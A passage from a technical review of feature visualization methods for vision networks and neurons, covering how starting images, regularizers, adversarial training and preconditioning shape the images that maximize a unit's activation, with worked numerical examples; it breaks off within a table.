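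The researchers also tested whether the diverse images worked merely because they resembled the best image. They showed the mice 20 diverse images per neuron, which evoked on average 75% of the response to the best image. As a control, they changed the best image in random directions, keeping it closer to the original than any of the diverse images were. These controls evoked only 55% as much response as the diverse images, and natural image patches chosen to lie equally close evoked 63% as much. The diverse images therefore did not work merely because they resembled the best one. The sets were also stable. When the researchers started from noise instead of the best image, or used a different model architecture, the new set for a neuron resembled its old set much more than the sets of other neurons. Agreement between whole sets is better evidence about a neuron's range than agreement between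 single images.

Photographs provide another standard. Ding and colleagues searched 41 million crops of natural images with their model, and only 0.17% produced more than 64% of the best image's response. An image that reaches only two thirds of the maximum can therefore still excite these neurons more strongly than almost any natural image. The gap is even wider for the channel in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* that mixed animal parts. Its optimized images reached an activation of 14.3, while its normal range is 3 to 5. A 90% rule would set the threshold at about 12.9, more than twice the top of that range, while an image at 35% of the optimized maximum would match the top of the range.

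An image should therefore count against an exclusivity claim if it activates the unit clearly more than control images at a similar distance and most ordinary photographs do. A fixed percentage of the optimized maximum is a worse test because an image at 60% could refute the claim for one unit, while an image at 90% could be unremarkable for another that responds strongly to nearly everything.

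## Starting from photographs instead of noise

Researchers can get different images for the same unit without adding a diversity term, which pushes images apart during optimization. They change only the starting image, most often from noise to a photograph or an average of several photographs. The results are usually easier to recognize, but an object that appears in them, such as a pepper, may have been in the photograph from the beginning. If the starting image was noise, the pepper must have come from the optimization.

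### Averages of similar photographs

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues introduced multifaceted feature visualization, where a facet is one of the kinds of image that a unit responds to. They applied it to CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. For a class output such as "bell pepper", the method has five steps:

1. Pass the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of fc7, the last layer before the class outputs.
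2. Reduce each record to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the records vary most. Then reduce it to two with t-SNE, which places similar records close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which looks for ten centres that lie close to the points around them.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest to each centre, pixel by pixel.
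5. Run activation maximization from each average, with the same settings every time.

Hidden units don't correspond to a class, so for each one the researchers started with the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated it most.

The images for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Those for "movie theater" included rows of seats in front of a stage, and the outside of the building by day and by night. Those for "grocery store" included shelves of produce, a cashier and a shopfront. The network labelled two of the grocery images "custard apple" and "fig" with more confidence than "grocery store". Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the differences between a unit's facets grew from small changes in rotation and colour to entirely different objects. Nguyen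 and colleagues chose these hidden-unit examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such variety is.

One comparison isolates the effect of the starting image. Both runs used a regularizer that updated the centre of the image more than the edges. The run with an ordinary start produced a single milk can with no setting. The other started from an average of 15 milk-can photographs, which had a blurry brown area, and produced a milk can on a table. Starting from averaged photographs also made colours more natural. Backgrounds had hardly varied between classes with earlier methods, but now some images were clearly set under water or under a blue sky. The finished milk can and a finished cheeseburger were both smaller than their outlines in the averages, so the runs did more than sharpen the starting images.

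Nguyen and colleagues did not know why averages help. An average may supply a rough colour layout for the run to fill in, or it may contain faint copies of all 15 photographs, of which the run recovers one or more. They blended pairs of photographs in different proportions and started runs from the blends. The runs usually produced one kind of image or the other, not a hybrid, as the second explanation predicts. But details such as the number of ostriches matched neither photograph, which fits the first explanation better. The researchers called these observations "not conclusive".

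### How much of a facet was already in the start

The researcher sets the number of facets by choosing the number of clusters. With ten clusters, even a class whose photographs all looked alike would supply ten averages. The clusters exist before optimization begins, and they reflect how the photographs of the class vary, whether or not the unit is sensitive to that variation.

A linear unit shows how the start can survive. If a(x) = w·x and the program does not rescale or regularize the image, then after T steps from a starting image x₀ the result is

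x = x₀ + Tηw

Optimization leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. Suppose the unit responds to the outline of a pepper and ignores colour. Starting from a green average photograph then produces a green pepper, and starting from a red one produces a red pepper. Both images activate the unit, but their colours come from the photographs. A reader who concluded that the unit had learned green and red peppers separately would be mistaking its invariance to colour for two preferences.

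A regularizer can gradually remove the starting photograph. If it shrinks the image's pixel values by 1% after every step, 37% of the photograph is left after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

Optimizing an unrelated unit from the same average can help separate the two contributions. If that unit has weights v, the result is x₀ + Tηv, and the difference between the two results is Tη(w − v), which doesn't depend on the start. Real units aren't linear, so subtracting the images won't work as neatly, but comparing them is still informative. Suppose "milk can" is optimized from the green-pepper average. If the result shows green peppers, the peppers came from the start. If it shows a green milk can, the colour came from the start and the object from the unit. If the green vanishes for "milk can" but remains for "bell pepper", green is at least more compatible with activating the pepper unit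 than the milk-can unit. A run with the regularizer alone and no unit would show how smoothing changes the average. The people judging the images should not know which unit or start produced them.

Nguyen and colleagues published the other half of this comparison, keeping the unit the same and starting from images unrelated to it. They clustered photographs that strongly activate the "ostrich" output but show no ostriches, then averaged each cluster, which gave averages of other birds, or of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. Optimization from these averages often still produced ostriches. This is good evidence for the content claim, because the ostriches cannot have come from the starting images.

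Other runs are harder to interpret. A run that started from a photograph of a stuffed pepper seemed to draw a whole pepper. The network may never have associated stuffing with the class, or whole peppers may have a larger basin of attraction. A run for "fishing reel" that started from a photograph of a fish on grass added more fish but no reels. The output may respond to fish, which often appear beside reels in the training photographs. But optimizing an unrelated unit from the same photograph might also have added fish, and only that control could distinguish the two explanations.

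*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) includes a full grid of visualizations, with a row for each starting image and a column for each unit. The starting images were noise and randomly chosen photographs, the units came from the last layer before the class outputs of a ResNet-50, and there was no regularizer. In a network with ordinary training, the results often resembled the starting image, whichever unit the program maximized. The researchers also used adversarial training, which adds to each training photograph the small change that most increases the network's error. In the network trained this way, a unit produced the same recognizable concept from every starting image, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. But adversarial training produces a different network, so we can't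 use these images to determine what the ordinary network's units detect.

### Why a single photograph can yield an adversarial example

One adversarial example in the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues is a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after a slight change.

Such small changes work because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a linear unit has weights that all have the same size w but differ in sign, and the image has n = 150,528 numbers, as a 224 by 224 colour photograph does. Changing every number by ε to match the sign of its weight raises the activation by nεw, because the effects all add up. Raising or lowering each number by ε at random typically changes the activation by only √n·εw, because most of the effects cancel. Following the gradient is therefore √n, or about 388, times as effective. Random changes would typically have to be about 388 grey levels, more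 than the full range of 255, to have as much effect as a change of one grey level that follows the gradient.

An altered photograph still shows the photographed object, whereas viewers see no object in the result when the same kind of step starts from noise. This image does activate the unit as claimed, but the bus in it came from the original photograph and is not evidence that the unit responds to buses.

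The same change would work on every photograph for a linear unit, but for deep networks, and apparently for brains, the change has to suit the photograph. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used a network model to design changes that would excite chosen sites in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys. The model predicted that adding a single fixed pattern to every photograph would generally have no net effect. Changes tailored to each photograph were nearly invisible, yet they could drive a site far above its usual range. One site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for 50 unaltered photographs and averaged 514 for the altered versions. A second site had a range of 78 to 223 and then averaged 252, and a third had a range of 27 to 164 and then averaged 152.

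Starting from a photograph does not always have this result. In the ostrich and pepper runs, Nguyen and colleagues smoothed the image after every step, which tends to suppress fine patterns, and the program redrew the main subject.

### Changing a photograph to explain it

Some methods aim to explain a network's response to a particular photograph. A researcher may want to know why a network mistook a photograph of a barber's shop for a truck, and an image optimized from noise has no clear connection to that photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin, Fel and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that starts from the photograph and exaggerates whatever in it activates the unit. In the barber's shop, the method made a wrinkled curtain look more like the side of a truck.

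Earlier attempts on networks without adversarial training had usually failed in one of two ways. Without a constraint, new objects appeared all over the image. With a constraint that kept the image close to the photograph, nothing visible changed, as in an adversarial example. Hamblin and colleagues looked for a middle course by maximizing

a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

Here x₀ is the photograph and h(x) is the list of activations in an early layer of the network. The random crop τ is the same for both images and changes during the run. The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the image close to the photograph. If λ is too small, the image drifts away from the photograph, and if λ is too large, the image doesn't visibly change. The useful range of λ differed between two networks but hardly varied across 50 photographs in the same network.

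The layer in which the program measures distance also matters. Measuring it in pixels produced faint patterns across the whole image, and measuring it in a deep layer allowed new objects to appear. The researchers explain the problem with pixels by comparing a dark grey image, a light grey image and one with alternating dark and light stripes. If the two greys differ by 1 at each of n pixels, the plain images are √n apart, while the striped image differs from each at only half the pixels and so is √(n/2) away. The striped image is therefore closer to each plain image than they are to each other, although a person would call it the odd one out. This is why a pixel penalty penalizes faint stripes only slightly. An early layer contains edge detectors that respond to the stripes, so a penalty there penalizes them more.

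Accentuation can also mislead when the unit is unrelated to the photograph. Hamblin and colleagues took a photograph of an iguana and accentuated the class outputs that it inhibited most. Accentuating one of these outputs made the iguana look like a school bus. The network had detected nothing like a school bus in the original, but a reader could easily conclude that it had. The amount of change doesn't show whether the feature was present either, because a photograph that already suits the unit perfectly may not change at all. The researchers therefore add a mask that reveals the changes only where the original photograph contributed to the activation. They set the mask's scale by comparing the photograph with many others, so that an image without the feature can stay entirely masked.

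In another check, they gave random weights to more and more of the network's layers and accentuated a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards four bird classes. The changes lost their connection to the intended birds, as they should if the method depends on what the network has learned. With enough random layers, the penalty dominated and the photograph stayed as it was, so an accentuation can look natural even when the network has contributed nothing to it.

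Accentuation helped people modestly. Hamblin and colleagues asked nearly 300 participants which of two image crops would activate a hidden unit more strongly. The test used crops that activated the unit but were unlike the photograph that activated it most. Participants who saw an accentuation were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 55.9% for those who saw that photograph and 50.3% for those who saw no explanation. The reported p-value for accentuation's advantage is 0.021, but the standard errors are about 5 percentage points, twice its lead over the photograph.

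Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to models of monkey neurons in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They were looking for mismatches that accurate predictions for ordinary photographs can hide.

### Random and photographic starts in a gradient-free search

The most systematic tests of starting conditions come from a method designed to work without gradients, which aren't available from a living brain. In *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, Xiao and Kreiman (2019) tested their search program, XDream, on network units standing in for neurons. The program starts with 20 codes, which are lists of numbers that a trained image generator turns into images. It measures the unit's activation for each image, mixes the more successful codes, adds random changes and repeats the process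 for 500 generations, or 10,000 images in all.

The researchers first replaced their usual set of 20 random codes with ten other random sets. The standard deviation of the final activation was below 10%, and the new sets did as well on average as the original. The final images differed pixel by pixel but kept similar colours and shapes. The researchers showed this similarity with examples for only three class outputs, but measured activations for up to 100 units in each layer. The test is therefore stronger evidence that activation is stable than that content is. The generator also limits every run to images it can produce, which may make the results more alike than those of a search over pixels.

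The journal version, *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020), adds a test of whether images from different starts belong together. The researchers took the codes of two final images and measured the unit's activation for codes along the straight line between them. The midpoint activated the unit less than either end did, especially in later layers, but still more than most photographs did. They point out that the two images may belong to separate groups, or to one group with a curved shape. The idealized complex cell from the previous section, which adds two squared filter outputs, is a curved case. Its filter outputs are (1, 0) at one phase and (0, 1) at a phase 90 degrees away, and both give an activation of 1. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), gives only 0.5, even though gradually shifting the stripes from one phase to the other would keep the activation at 1 throughout. So a dip along the straight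 line doesn't by itself show that a unit has two peaks.

Xiao and Kreiman then ranked more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activated each unit, and started from the 20 best, 20 from the middle or the 20 worst. They converted photographs to codes in two ways. One method adjusted a code until the generator's image matched the photograph's pixels. The other used the photograph's activations in CaffeNet's layer fc6 as the code, because the generator was trained to turn those activations back into images. The table gives the gain in final activation from starting with the best photographs instead of the worst, calculated from the slopes they report. A gain of 1 would equal the unit's activation for its best photograph.

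| CaffeNet layer | Codes matched to pixels | Codes taken from fc6 |
|---|---|---|
| conv2 (early) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| conv4 (middle) | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| fc6 (late) | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| fc8 (class outputs) | 0.11 | 0.71 |

The gains in conv2 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Xiao and Kreiman call the improvement in the higher layers slight, which is fair for codes matched to pixels but understates a gain of 0.71. The middle and worst photographs did about as well as random codes, so the advantage came from knowing in advance some of the photographs that activate the unit most strongly. Better starts led to higher activations, so searches from ordinary starts had often not found the best available image for a class output within 10,000 attempts.

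The same photographs helped much more when their codes were made from fc6 activations than when their codes were matched to pixels. A likely reason is that the network computes its class outputs from the fc6 activations, so a code made from them preserves the information that determines those outputs, while a code matched to pixels may lose it. For the photographic starts, Xiao and Kreiman report activations but do not compare the final images, so we can't tell whether a search that began with goldfish photographs ended with a different kind of goldfish from one that began with random codes.

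## One object class under many regularizers

Yosinski and colleagues showed in 2015 how much a picture can depend on the regularizer. They visualized the same network's class output for "gorilla" under four regularizer settings and printed nine images for each, so consistent differences between the four groups come from the settings. All of their regularizers were simple, hand-set rules about pixels, and none came from a trained image generator.

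### What the four operations remove

Without a regularizer, gradient ascent tends to produce extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns, and copies of a motif with no overall arrangement. Yosinski and colleagues call these "hacks" and combined four operations to suppress them. In their network, a pixel value of zero means the average ImageNet colour at that position, so pixels set to zero show that colour rather than black.

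Decay multiplies every number in the image by 1 − θ, so that a few extreme values cannot dominate. For a linear unit the gradient g never changes, and the image settles where the shrinking cancels the step:

x = (1 − θ)(x + ηg), which gives x = ((1 − θ)/θ)·ηg

With a decay of θ = 0.3, the image stops growing at 2.3 times the size of one step. With θ = 0.0001, it could grow to 9,999 times that size. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image does, so strong decay produces a picture that reflects only the last few gradients.

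Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. A Gaussian blur of width σ pixels multiplies the strength of a wave with f cycles per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²f²). One blur of width 1 pixel leaves stripes that repeat every 4 pixels at 29% of their original strength, and stripes that repeat every 20 pixels at 95%. Five such blurs with no gradient steps in between would leave the fine stripes at 0.2% and the coarse ones at 78%. Fine detail can therefore survive only if the gradient keeps restoring it.

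The other two operations blank out parts of the image. The gradient is almost never exactly zero at any pixel, so every region drifts towards some pattern that raises the activation slightly, even if the main object is elsewhere. Clipping by norm sets the faintest pixels to zero, judged by the norm of their red, green and blue values. Clipping by contribution does the same to the pixels that contribute least to the activation. Measuring a pixel's contribution exactly would mean setting it to zero and running the network again, repeated for all 51,529 pixels, so Yosinski and colleagues estimated it by multiplying each colour value by its gradient, adding the three products and ignoring the sign.

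Clipping by norm and clipping by contribution can remove different pixels. Suppose one pixel in a greyscale image has a value of 0.2 and a gradient of 5, while another has a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.1. Their estimated contributions are 1 and 0.2. Clipping by norm would remove the faint pixel, despite its larger estimated contribution, while clipping by contribution would remove the bright one.

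### Four settings out of 300

Each operation helped somewhat on its own, but too much decay made the optimization fail, and too much clipping made the images harder to interpret. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations, looked at the images, and kept four combinations that complemented each other.

| Look of the gorillas | Decay per step | Blur | Faintest pixels set to zero | Least important pixels set to zero |
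|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse regions | None | Width 0.5, every 4 steps | 50% | None |
| Fine detail | 30% | None | 20% | None |
| Smooth, coarse shapes | 0.01% | Width 1.0, every 4 steps | None | None |
| Mostly blank | None | Width 0.5, every 4 steps | None | 90% |

The first three descriptions follow the researchers' own. The researchers don't describe the last group separately, but a setting that blanks 90% of the pixels presumably produced some of the "sparse outlines" they mention. They thought the smooth setting was the best single choice and used it for most of their other classes, but they found looking at all four together more informative.

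The differences largely follow from the settings. The gorillas with fine detail were made without blur and with strong decay, which kept the picture close to the most recent gradients, and these contain a lot of fine structure. The sparse gorillas have empty surroundings because the program emptied them. It would be unsafe to conclude from the sparse gorillas alone that the class output doesn't depend on the background, or from the smooth ones alone that it doesn't depend on the texture of fur.

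The number of gorillas in a picture is no better as evidence, because the regularizer can change it. Nguyen and colleagues noted in 2016 that visualizations of the class "beacon" often contain many lighthouses or pieces of lighthouses, while a typical training photograph shows one. In a preliminary experiment, whose images they did not publish, a strong smoothing penalty often changed the layout and left a single blurry object in the centre.

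All four settings produced recognizable gorillas, which is better evidence about the network. Decay, blurring and clipping contain no information about what a gorilla looks like, and the smooth setting produced different objects for different class outputs, so the objects must depend on the outputs. This supports a broad form of the content claim for "gorilla", that something with the overall look of a gorilla activates the output. However, Yosinski and colleagues don't report the activations, so we can't tell whether the output responds equally to all four versions.

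This evidence is somewhat weaker because the researchers chose the settings knowing which class they were visualizing and looking for recognizable images. If each setting had a 2% chance of producing shapes that someone expecting a gorilla would accept as one, about six of 300 settings would pass by luck. The nine images per setting make luck a less likely explanation, provided the researchers did not select those too. For each of the other classes, they did select the images, choosing four interpretable ones. They write that a viewer can nearly always guess the class from such a set, but they report no experiment testing this with people who didn't know the class.

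Choosing settings because they produce recognizable images can also hide a real response. If some settings had revealed that the "gorilla" output responds to an odd texture or to dense foliage, those images would have looked like failures. The risk is greater for hidden units, because they have no label to check a recognizable picture against. It would be fairer to choose the settings on one group of units, apply them unchanged to another, and publish all the results.

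### More variation in deeper layers

Yosinski and colleagues also used the smooth setting to visualize units in all eight layers of the network, running it from four different random starts for each unit. The results varied more in deeper layers, with a large jump between the fifth layer (the last convolutional one) and the sixth. The researchers took this as a sign that deeper units have more invariances.

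That may be right, but the pictures are weak evidence for it. The researchers chose them by hand to show diversity and interpretability, and did not measure the differences between runs or the activations. If one of four images activates the unit much less than the others, it is a poorer local maximum rather than an equally good alternative. The jump also occurs between the fifth layer, where a unit receives input from one region of the image, and the sixth, where a unit receives input from the whole image, which leaves room for more layouts.

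In contrast, when Nguyen and colleagues started runs from averaged photographs, the runs often converged for hidden units in the sixth and seventh layers of a very similar network. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different regularizers and starting images. But variation between runs apparently depends on those choices as well as on the unit, so it isn't a direct measure of the unit's invariance. Agreement between runs doesn't show that a unit lacks invariance either, since runs for the complex cell described earlier agreed even though the cell responds at every phase.

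### Where the fine patterns come from

Researchers have proposed two main causes for the patterns that regularizers remove, one in the network's learned weights and one in its architecture. Regularizers would need less justification if these patterns were merely a fault of the optimization.

Yosinski and colleagues suggested the first. Natural photographs contain more energy in coarse patterns than in fine ones, so first-layer filters for coarse edges are usually more active. Across the ImageNet validation photographs and four separately trained networks, the mean activation was 90 for the five coarsest edge filters and 5.4 for the five finest. The weights from the fine filters would have to be about 17 times as large for both kinds of filter to influence a second-layer unit equally.

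The gradient is proportional to those weights. If the two filters have the same norm and don't overlap, a gradient step moves the image 17 times as far along the fine filter as along the coarse one. Each unit of that movement also raises the activation 17 times as much, so the fine filter accounts for about 280 times as much of the increase. The two filters would contribute equally on photographs, but almost all of the activation added by optimization would come from fine patterns.

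The researchers called this explanation tentative. They measured the activations but only inferred the larger weights, and the explanation depends on the assumption that a filter's mean activation represents its behaviour well. They also suggested that a similar effect in higher layers might make visualizations overrepresent rare features. Blurring would not correct this, because rare features are not necessarily fine patterns.

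*Feature Visualization* points instead to the architecture, in particular to pooling and convolutions with a stride. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its small grid of weights two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) works through an example with a 16 by 16 image and a 2 by 2 grid of weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. The gradient of the summed output is a repeating pattern in which three pixels of every block have the value 1 and the fourth has −1, even though the image is uniform. With a stride of 1, the pattern would disappear away from the edge, because every pixel there would meet all four weights and have a gradient of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

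Max-pooling has a related effect. It passes on only the largest number in each small window, so only that position receives a gradient, while average pooling spreads the gradient evenly. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) tested this in a ResNet-50 in *Saliency Strikes Back*. The share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling operation, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly reduced it. An untrained ResNet-50, which has no learned weights, showed a similar trend, so the architecture must be at least part of the cause. Both explanations may apply to a trained network.

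Muzellec and colleagues also found that a gradient without its high frequencies predicted the effect of small changes to a photograph almost as well as the full gradient did. They were studying heat maps that show which parts of a photograph influenced a decision, and filtering is a sensible repair for those. Activation maximization, however, follows the gradient for hundreds of steps, and the resulting fine patterns do activate the unit strongly, so blurring removes patterns that affect the network, whatever their origin. Blurring also removes real edges, as *Feature Visualization* acknowledges.

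If the architecture alone can shape a gradient, it may also shape the finished picture. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) synthesized textures with an untrained network. The paper concludes that a visualization that works equally well on an untrained network is evidence about the architecture, not the training. An untrained network is unlikely to produce gorillas as well as a trained one, but it could produce the repeated textures of early layers equally well.

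### Recognizable images without a penalty

Engstrom and colleagues replaced the penalty with adversarial training, which produced the recognizable images described in the previous section. Their program took 200 plain gradient steps of size 1 and kept the image within a distance of 1,000 of the starting image. This limit excluded no images, because two images of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1 are at most 388 apart.

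Engstrom and colleagues then asked whether regularizers could make an ordinary network's images equally clear. They applied random shifts and rotations to VGG16, a 16-layer classifier, and visualized the first four units of the last layer before the class outputs. The images looked better than unregularized ones but still showed no consistent, recognizable concept. They found the same in the GoogLeNet images that Olah and colleagues had published, which were made with a fuller set of techniques. Engstrom and colleagues argued that a regularizer chosen for visual appeal makes it hard to separate its own effect from the model's and may suppress features that the network uses.

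This doesn't undermine the gorilla images, because they visualize a different kind of unit. Training pushes the "gorilla" output to match a label that people understand, but nothing requires a hidden unit in the layer before it to match a single concept. The networks and regularizers also differed from those of Yosinski and colleagues, and the judgment that the images showed no concept was made by eye. The comparison does show that a regularizer can make a picture look more natural without making clear what the unit responds to.

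The same plain procedure worked on adversarially trained networks, so the optimizer alone can't explain the noise in visualizations of ordinary networks. Ordinary networks do respond to patterns that people can't interpret, and regularization hides those patterns. The exclusivity claim, that an output responds to gorillas and little else, is therefore probably false for an ordinary network even before anyone looks for a second kind of object.

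Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain why training makes such a difference. Some changes to a photograph lead to another plausible photograph, and others lead away from natural images. If a network is much less sensitive to the unnatural changes, its gradient points mostly along the natural ones. For example, if the slope is 1 in a natural direction and 10 in an unnatural one, a gradient step moves the image ten times as far in the unnatural direction. If training reduces the slope of 10 to 0.1, the step moves the image ten times as far in the natural direction. Srinivas and Bordt found that this kind of robustness correlates well with how closely a network's gradients resemble those of generative models. They also identified a regime in which networks are too robust.

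Adversarial training still depends on human choices. Engstrom and colleagues describe it as a prior on what the network learns, because the researcher chooses which image changes the network must ignore and picks ones that people ignore too. Their changes had a norm of up to 3, which is about two grey levels per pixel value if spread evenly. The resulting network also differs greatly from the ordinary one. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 57.9%, while accuracy on adversarially altered ones rose from 0.1% to 35.2%.

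Two studies from 2025 extend the comparison to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts images and texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the two match, so a caption defines a direction in activation space that a program can optimize an image to match. One of these studies, *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), did this starting from a noisy grey image. Ordinary CLIP models produced mostly noise, while adversarially trained versions produced recognizable subjects, including famous paintings and people.

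Croce and colleagues also optimized images to match the numbers a model computes from a photograph instead of a caption. With an adversarially trained CLIP model, different seeds gave images that differed mainly by small shifts or a mirror flip. Images optimized with an adversarially trained version of DINO, another image model, reproduced the content of the photographs but often contained a pattern of squares. The researchers attribute the squares to the model's architecture, which divides the input into large patches.

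However, recognizable images do not require adversarial training. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used ordinary CLIP models and built each image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel to 224 by 224, all optimized together. Optimizing pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern. Adding random alterations and averaging over three CLIP models gave some structure, and adding the many resolutions gave a coherent picture. They illustrate each stage with only one image, but they also show many finished scenes, such as volcanic eruptions and Cambridge on a winter night. The volcanoes must come from CLIP, since no trained image generator was involved and a sum of resolutions contains no information about volcanoes.

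An ordinary network can therefore contain content that people recognize and also respond to noise, and the constraint determines which of the two a viewer sees. Fort and Whitaker also show that a constraint chosen for appearance can hide a network's response to written text. They penalized any match between the image and the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tends to favour images that spell out the caption. A picture of the word "volcano" may be a poor picture of a volcano, but it is accurate evidence of what activates the corresponding direction in CLIP, and someone who saw only the penalized pictures would not learn that the written word activates it.

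### Regularization as interpretation

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, argues that a visualization is already an interpretation of the network before anyone looks at it. A network's internal states have too many dimensions to picture, so researchers reduce them to something viewable, then use a regularizer to favour images that resemble natural ones. But an internal state may correspond to no human concept, in which case the regularized image represents it with things people already recognize.

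Offert's example is a set of images Gabriel Goh made from a Yahoo network for detecting pornography. The images the network rated least pornographic showed hills and streams, although pornography has no obvious opposite. Goh thought the photographs used as negative examples in training were the likely reason. If so, the visualization showed something true about the network, even though it used a trained image generator, which is a much stronger constraint than a blur. But the landscapes might also have been easy for the generator to produce, and the images alone can't rule that out.

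The usual reply is that some constraint is unavoidable. *Feature Visualization* argues that an unconstrained search ends in adversarial examples, which reveal little about how a network works in real use. It places the methods on a spectrum from weak to strong constraints. Weak constraints are less likely to add misleading associations, such as an object that often appears beside the one the unit detects, but they produce images less like the network's normal inputs. Strong constraints produce more realistic images but are more likely to add such associations. Even without a regularizer, the step size and the coordinates used to represent the image affect which patterns appear.

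Recent papers accept the trade-off openly. *SALVE* penalizes large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels so that its images are "visually coherent, rather than adversarial or noisy". *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* says its regularizers keep the search "on the human-interpretable manifold", which is close to how Offert describes regularizers. Restricting the search this way is reasonable when a researcher wants to know which recognizable things activate a unit. It becomes a problem when the researcher then cites the result as evidence that the unit represents a human concept, because the method was set up to avoid any other result.

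Offert recommends showing many images instead of one. This helps most when the images come from different regularizers, as the four groups of gorilla images do. Thirty-six gorilla images made with the same strong blur would all lack fine fur, whether or not the class output responds to fine fur.

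## Step size, number of steps and the coordinates of the image

Blurs and penalties steer the optimization toward certain images. A different step size, number of steps or set of coordinates doesn't change any image's activation, and usually doesn't change which images are local maxima. These settings can still affect which picture a researcher publishes, because a run can stop before it reaches a maximum and a unit can have several maxima.

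### The 2017 recipe

Most images in *Feature Visualization* come from the settings listed in the first section: 2,560 Adam steps at a rate of 0.05, in Fourier frequencies and decorrelated colours. At every step, the program also makes these changes, in order, to the copy of the image that enters the network:

1. Pad the copy by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
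3. Rescale it by −5%, −2.5%, 0, 2.5% or 5%.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

These random changes favour patterns that still activate the unit after a small movement, a property called transformation robustness. They work well against the grid patterns that strided convolutions produce. In the example from the previous section, the gradient was 1 at three pixels of every two-by-two block and −1 at the fourth. Random shifts put the −1 on each of the four positions about equally often. Over many steps, each pixel's gradient therefore averages (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the grid disappears. Rotation and rescaling leave the centre fixed and move points more the farther they are from it. At 100 pixels from the centre, a 5-degree rotation moves a point by about 9 pixels and a 5% rescaling moves it by 5.

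Unlike the other settings in this section, transformations move the maxima. The program maximizes the average activation over many altered copies of the image, so a pattern that activates the unit only in one exact position may no longer be a maximum.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* compared four strengths of transformation on Stable Diffusion. The weakest was no transformation, and the strongest used shifts of 16, rotations of 45 degrees and a rescaling factor of 1.8. For most of the six ordinary channels, the mildest nonzero setting looked best. Without transformations, the images contained dense repeating patterns. For one channel, the mild setting produced hills and trees, while the strongest produced only abstract colour.

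With weak regularization, the image for one sparse-autoencoder feature looked like a muddy crowd. With strong transformations it showed cables, which also appeared in training images that activated the feature. Two penalties on extreme values in the optimized image could produce the same change. The researchers suggest that regularization helped the optimization escape an uninterpretable local maximum. Measuring the feature's activation for both images would help test this, because if the crowd activated the feature as strongly as the cables did, it would be a second response rather than a failed run. In either case, a researcher who had tried only the weak setting might have claimed that the feature represented crowds.

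### The same maxima by a different path

Suppose the program adjusts a list of coordinates u and computes the image as x = Bu, where B is a fixed matrix. The gradient with respect to u is Bᵀ∇a(x), so a step of size η in u moves the image by

Δx = ηBBᵀ∇a(x)

If B is invertible, this movement is zero exactly where ∇a(x) is zero, so the new coordinates don't create or remove maxima. But BBᵀ changes the direction and length of each step. Changing coordinates for this purpose is called preconditioning.

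Let c be the strength of a coarse wave in the image and f the strength of a fine one, and suppose the gradients with respect to c and f are 1 and 5. A step of size 1 raises c by 1 and f by 5. Now suppose the program adjusts v instead of f, where f = v/10. The gradient with respect to v is 5/10 = 0.5, so v rises by 0.5 and f by only 0.05. As in the earlier example with x = 4u, the factor applies twice, here once in the gradient and once in converting v back to f, so f moves a hundredth as far as before.

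*Feature Visualization* scales the frequencies so that they all have equal energy. In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency is multiplied by about 1/10.

The researchers treated colour similarly, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. They measured these correlations in the training photographs and chose coordinates that remove them. For two colours with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, BBᵀ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. A gradient of (1, 1), which brightens both colours, then moves the image by (1.9, 1.9). A gradient of (1, −1), which increases the contrast between them, moves it by only (0.1, −0.1). Brightness therefore changes 19 times as fast as colour contrast, although strong contrasts can still form.

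A function with a single peak shows what this does to a run that stops early:

a(c, f) = c − c²/20 + 5f − f²/4

At c = f = 0 the gradients are 1 and 5, as before, and the peak is at c = f = 10. The table shows runs that start from zero with a step size of 1.

| Steps | Coarse wave, either coordinates | Fine wave, original coordinates | Fine wave, scaled coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
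| 20 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

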